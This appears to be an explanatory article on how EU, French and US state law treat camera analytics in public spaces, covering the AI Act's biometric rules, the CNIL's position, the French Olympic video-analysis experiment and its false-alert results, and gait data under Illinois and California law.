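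Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a reference database. Biometric categorisation assigns people to groups, and emotion recognition infers emotions or intentions. Here is how the main rules apply to public spaces:

| Use | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Police match gaits live against a wanted list | banned, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
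| Shopping centre matches gaits against a list of banned customers | high-risk | 2 December 2027* |
| Software infers race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from bodies | banned, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Software infers an illness from gait | high-risk | 2 December 2027* |
| Employer infers staff's emotions from posture | banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
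| Shop infers from posture that a customer intends to steal | high-risk | 2 December 2027* |

*Postponed from 2 August 2026.

"High-risk" systems are legal, but their developers must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and provide for human oversight. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to revise the timetable for these duties, which cover biometrics among other uses. The revision takes effect only after formal adoption and publication. Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation have also had to inform the people exposed to it, except for some systems that the law permits for detecting crime.

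Many behaviour detectors fall under the rules on emotion recognition because those rules also cover inferring "intentions", however unreliable such inferences are. The recitals exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness, as well as the mere detection of obvious movements, so detecting that someone is running doesn't count. Labelling the runner "aggressive" probably does. The Commission's guidelines accept a shop or bank trying to spot customers about to commit a robbery only if the system doesn't also track employees. That would be hard to guarantee on a concourse where cleaners and ticket inspectors work all day.

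Sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, is mostly outside these rules, because the same guidelines exclude it from biometric categorisation. It is less clear whether the rules cover sorting by sex or age. The Act's high-risk list refers to "sensitive or protected" attributes, but a recital links these to the GDPR's list of sensitive data, which includes health but not sex or age.

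### France: the regulator's position and the right to object

France has a law for cameras that analyse behaviour without recognising faces, so it shows how these definitions work in practice. In July 2022, its data protection authority, the CNIL, published its position on "augmented" cameras, which it describes as cameras with video analytics software (CNIL, 2024). The CNIL's summary of the applicable law, *Déploiement de caméras « augmentées » ou « intelligentes » sur la voie publique* (2024), treats biometric recognition separately.

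The CNIL held that software processes personal data whenever the images contain people, even if it anonymises or destroys the images very soon after analysing them. Edge processing therefore reduces what an operator keeps but doesn't exempt the camera from the GDPR.

The CNIL also concluded that most uses would need a specific law or regulation, according to *CNIL's position on "smart" cameras in public spaces*. Statistics were the main exception. ActuIA reports that the CNIL accepted systems that produce only anonymous figures with no direct operational purpose, such as counts of metro passengers that show people which trains are least crowded.

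One reason for requiring a law is that the right to object is harder to honour in a station than on a website. When an operator relies on its own legitimate interests or on a public task, the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data, and the operator must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. To respect the commuter's objection, a station would need either a route without cameras or software that ignored her, which would have to identify her first.

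Industry groups drew different conclusions from this when the CNIL consulted them. AGORA (2023), a discussion group, argued that many operators couldn't create an alternative route, so a specific legal framework was necessary. PERIFEM (2023), which represents French retail chains, agreed that specific rules would give more certainty but said existing law already allowed many uses of intelligent video.

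Westfield, which tracks visitors by their clothing in many European shopping centres, didn't wait for a law. Spider's Web reports that Westfield's Warsaw centre relies on legitimate interests but tells visitors they can't object, because the processing is statistical and a suitable way to object would be hard to introduce. The first reason is stronger because the GDPR allows national law to limit objections to statistical processing, while difficulty alone is not an exception. The GDPR excuses operators from some other requests, such as requests for access, when they can't tell which data belong to the person asking, but that provision doesn't cover objections.

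### The French experiment and its results

In May 2023, before the Paris Olympics, France authorised an experiment in algorithmic video analysis at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. Article 10 of the law banned biometric identification, biometric data, facial recognition and automated links with other personal data. The software could only alert staff to events chosen in advance, such as someone entering a forbidden area. A decree removed the right to object.

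An official committee evaluated the results in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025). The table gives figures for the Paris transport operator RATP during the Olympics, the national railway SNCF over 56 days, and the Paris police during the Paralympics:

| Operator and event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
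| RATP, entering a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 78% |
| RATP, crowd density | 305 | 41 | 12% |
| SNCF, entering a forbidden area | 660 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, abandoned object | 206 | 423 | 67% |
| Police, crowd density | 359 | 42 | 10% |

Correct alerts weren't always useful. Of the RATP's 2,085 alerts, only 14 were operationally relevant, or about one in 150. During the Olympics, 81 of the 102 unattended objects that the SNCF's system correctly detected were cleaning equipment. At the Cannes film festival, another company's software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone to the scene.

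The fall detectors did worst. In Cannes, the software mistook a pavement for a person on the ground. The Paris police tried fall detection while setting up their system, found that it confused people with objects of similar size, and didn't use it during the events.

The table doesn't show how many incidents the software missed, because operators rarely had people watch the same video to check. Some operators also chose thresholds that kept alerts rare. The RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it had no such alerts during the Olympics.

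The ban on identifying people made some detections harder. If a passenger left a bag and a stranger stopped beside it, the software couldn't tell the stranger from the owner, so it might raise no alert. Matching people by their clothes could have solved this, but the committee noted that the software used no identifying details, not even clothing colour. The software also sometimes mistook seated people, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects, which shows that a system that uses no biometric data can still treat some groups worse than others.

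These results matter legally because an intrusion on privacy must be necessary and proportionate. Detecting people on railway tracks can reasonably be justified, since even a few useful alerts might save a life, but the fall detectors were hardly justifiable in the form that France tested.

The committee concluded that the experiment, as designed and run, did not infringe civil liberties. It considered the stored alerts, which give a time, a camera and a type of event, to be personal data while the matching video exists but generally not afterwards. It acknowledged a dispute over whether detecting a silhouette was biometric, since staff could then follow the person by eye from camera to camera, but accepted the practice for the time being. It thought the system probably wasn't high-risk under the AI Act because it only supported work people already did. That is debatable, since an alert determines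 which of thousands of passengers the staff look at.

People who made access requests had to reveal more about themselves to find out what the cameras had recorded. To find them in the recordings, an operator might ask for the time and place, a description of their clothes, a photograph and an identity document. The SNCF received 11 requests and granted three, for which it had to anonymise 24 video sequences to protect other passengers.

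### From 2025 to 2030

The original authorisation ended on 31 March 2025. A Sénat review that February had found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw reasons to extend the experiment. Parliament added an extension to a transport security law, but in April the Constitutional Council ruled that the extension had no connection, even an indirect one, with the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group. Lawmakers later extended the experiment to 2027, in connection with the 2030 Winter Olympics.

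A broader security law, RIPOST, has extended it to 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld most of that law on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Cameras no longer need to be near a particular event. The law also covers the surroundings of buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, and the interior minister decides which ones. The government set out this extension in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), which gives a tourist site as an example and left the ban on biometric data in place.

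La Quadrature du Net, in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), calls this a strategy of small steps. Authorisations can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists, which the group says could make them almost permanent. It also notes that officials had already found sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. The government answers that more varied and frequent use will produce better evidence. Longer trials would help only if operators also measure missed incidents. They could have done this in 2024 by staging some incidents.

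French law does not authorise shops to use software that looks for theft in customers' movements. Lawmakers dropped a proposal to allow it, but a separate Sénat bill would do so. La Quadrature du Net says that France's highest administrative court and the CNIL have found such systems illegal, and that shops keep installing them.

### Gait in Illinois and California

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and two of its best-known state privacy laws treat gait differently. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects a fixed list of identifiers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The list omits gait, and the law expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height and weight. A shop in Chicago could probably recognise customers by their walk without the written consent it would need to scan their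 faces.

In Illinois, a customer could still argue that a skeleton contains a scan of face geometry, because the common 17-point format includes the nose, eyes and ears. The argument would probably fail, since a federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) that the Illinois law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. An operator could avoid the issue by deleting those five points, which a fall detector hardly needs.

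California's Consumer Privacy Act defines biometric information to cover physiological and behavioural characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity. This includes "gait patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information. As in the EU, stricter rules apply when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely.

Illinois gives people a stronger remedy for the identifiers it covers. They can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. California lets people ask a business to delete their data or limit its use, but it doesn't generally require consent before collection, and people can sue only over certain data breaches. Neither law would help the commuter much if a public authority ran the station, because both apply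 mainly to private organisations.

### Four records from one concourse

The table shows how these rules apply to four of the station's records if a private company runs the station and keeps the records itself.

| Record | Personal data under the GDPR? | Subject to Article 9 as biometric data? | Biometric in Illinois? | Biometric in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly count of 600 people | no | no | no | no |
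| Overhead depth track | usually | if software matches people by body shape | no | if used to identify people |
| Skeleton sequence | usually | if software recognises people by it | probably not | if used to identify people |
| Clothing embedding | usually, while it can single someone out | probably not | no | probably not |

The camera processes personal data to produce the count, even though the count itself is anonymous. But a count of one person at 23:40 could be personal data if a colleague knows who was working late.

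Whether the depth track involves biometric data depends on how the software builds it. If the software follows the commuter only by her position from one frame to the next, it uses no biometric data. If it loses her behind a pillar and finds her again by her height and shoulders, it is using her body to recognise her. Both methods can produce the same track, so an auditor would need to examine the software as well as the database.

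The purpose test lets a station keep a year of skeleton recordings that could identify people by gait, as long as nobody uses them that way. Campaigners have good reason to distrust this, because commuters can't tell when the purpose changes. La Quadrature du Net (2023) accepts that the stricter rules apply only when the aim is unique identification, but argues that the state couldn't show that the Olympic system was absolutely necessary, and calls for a ban. Deleting skeletons within minutes would be a less drastic protection, and would leave little to reuse.

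The industry's case is strongest for the clothing embedding. Clothes aren't part of a person's body, the embeddings are much less useful the next day, and a vendor may be unable to learn anyone's name. After *EDPS v SRB*, a company that receives only the embeddings could argue that they aren't personal data in its hands. But the operator that creates them has the cameras, and its software uses the embeddings to single people out, so its claim to hold anonymous data is weak until it deletes the embeddings.

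The label "clothing embedding" also needs checking, because the network may have learned to use height and build as well. A regulator could film 100 volunteers, each in two different outfits, and see how often the software still matches them. If it does much better than chance, the embedding also describes their bodies, and the operator can't claim that it records only clothes.
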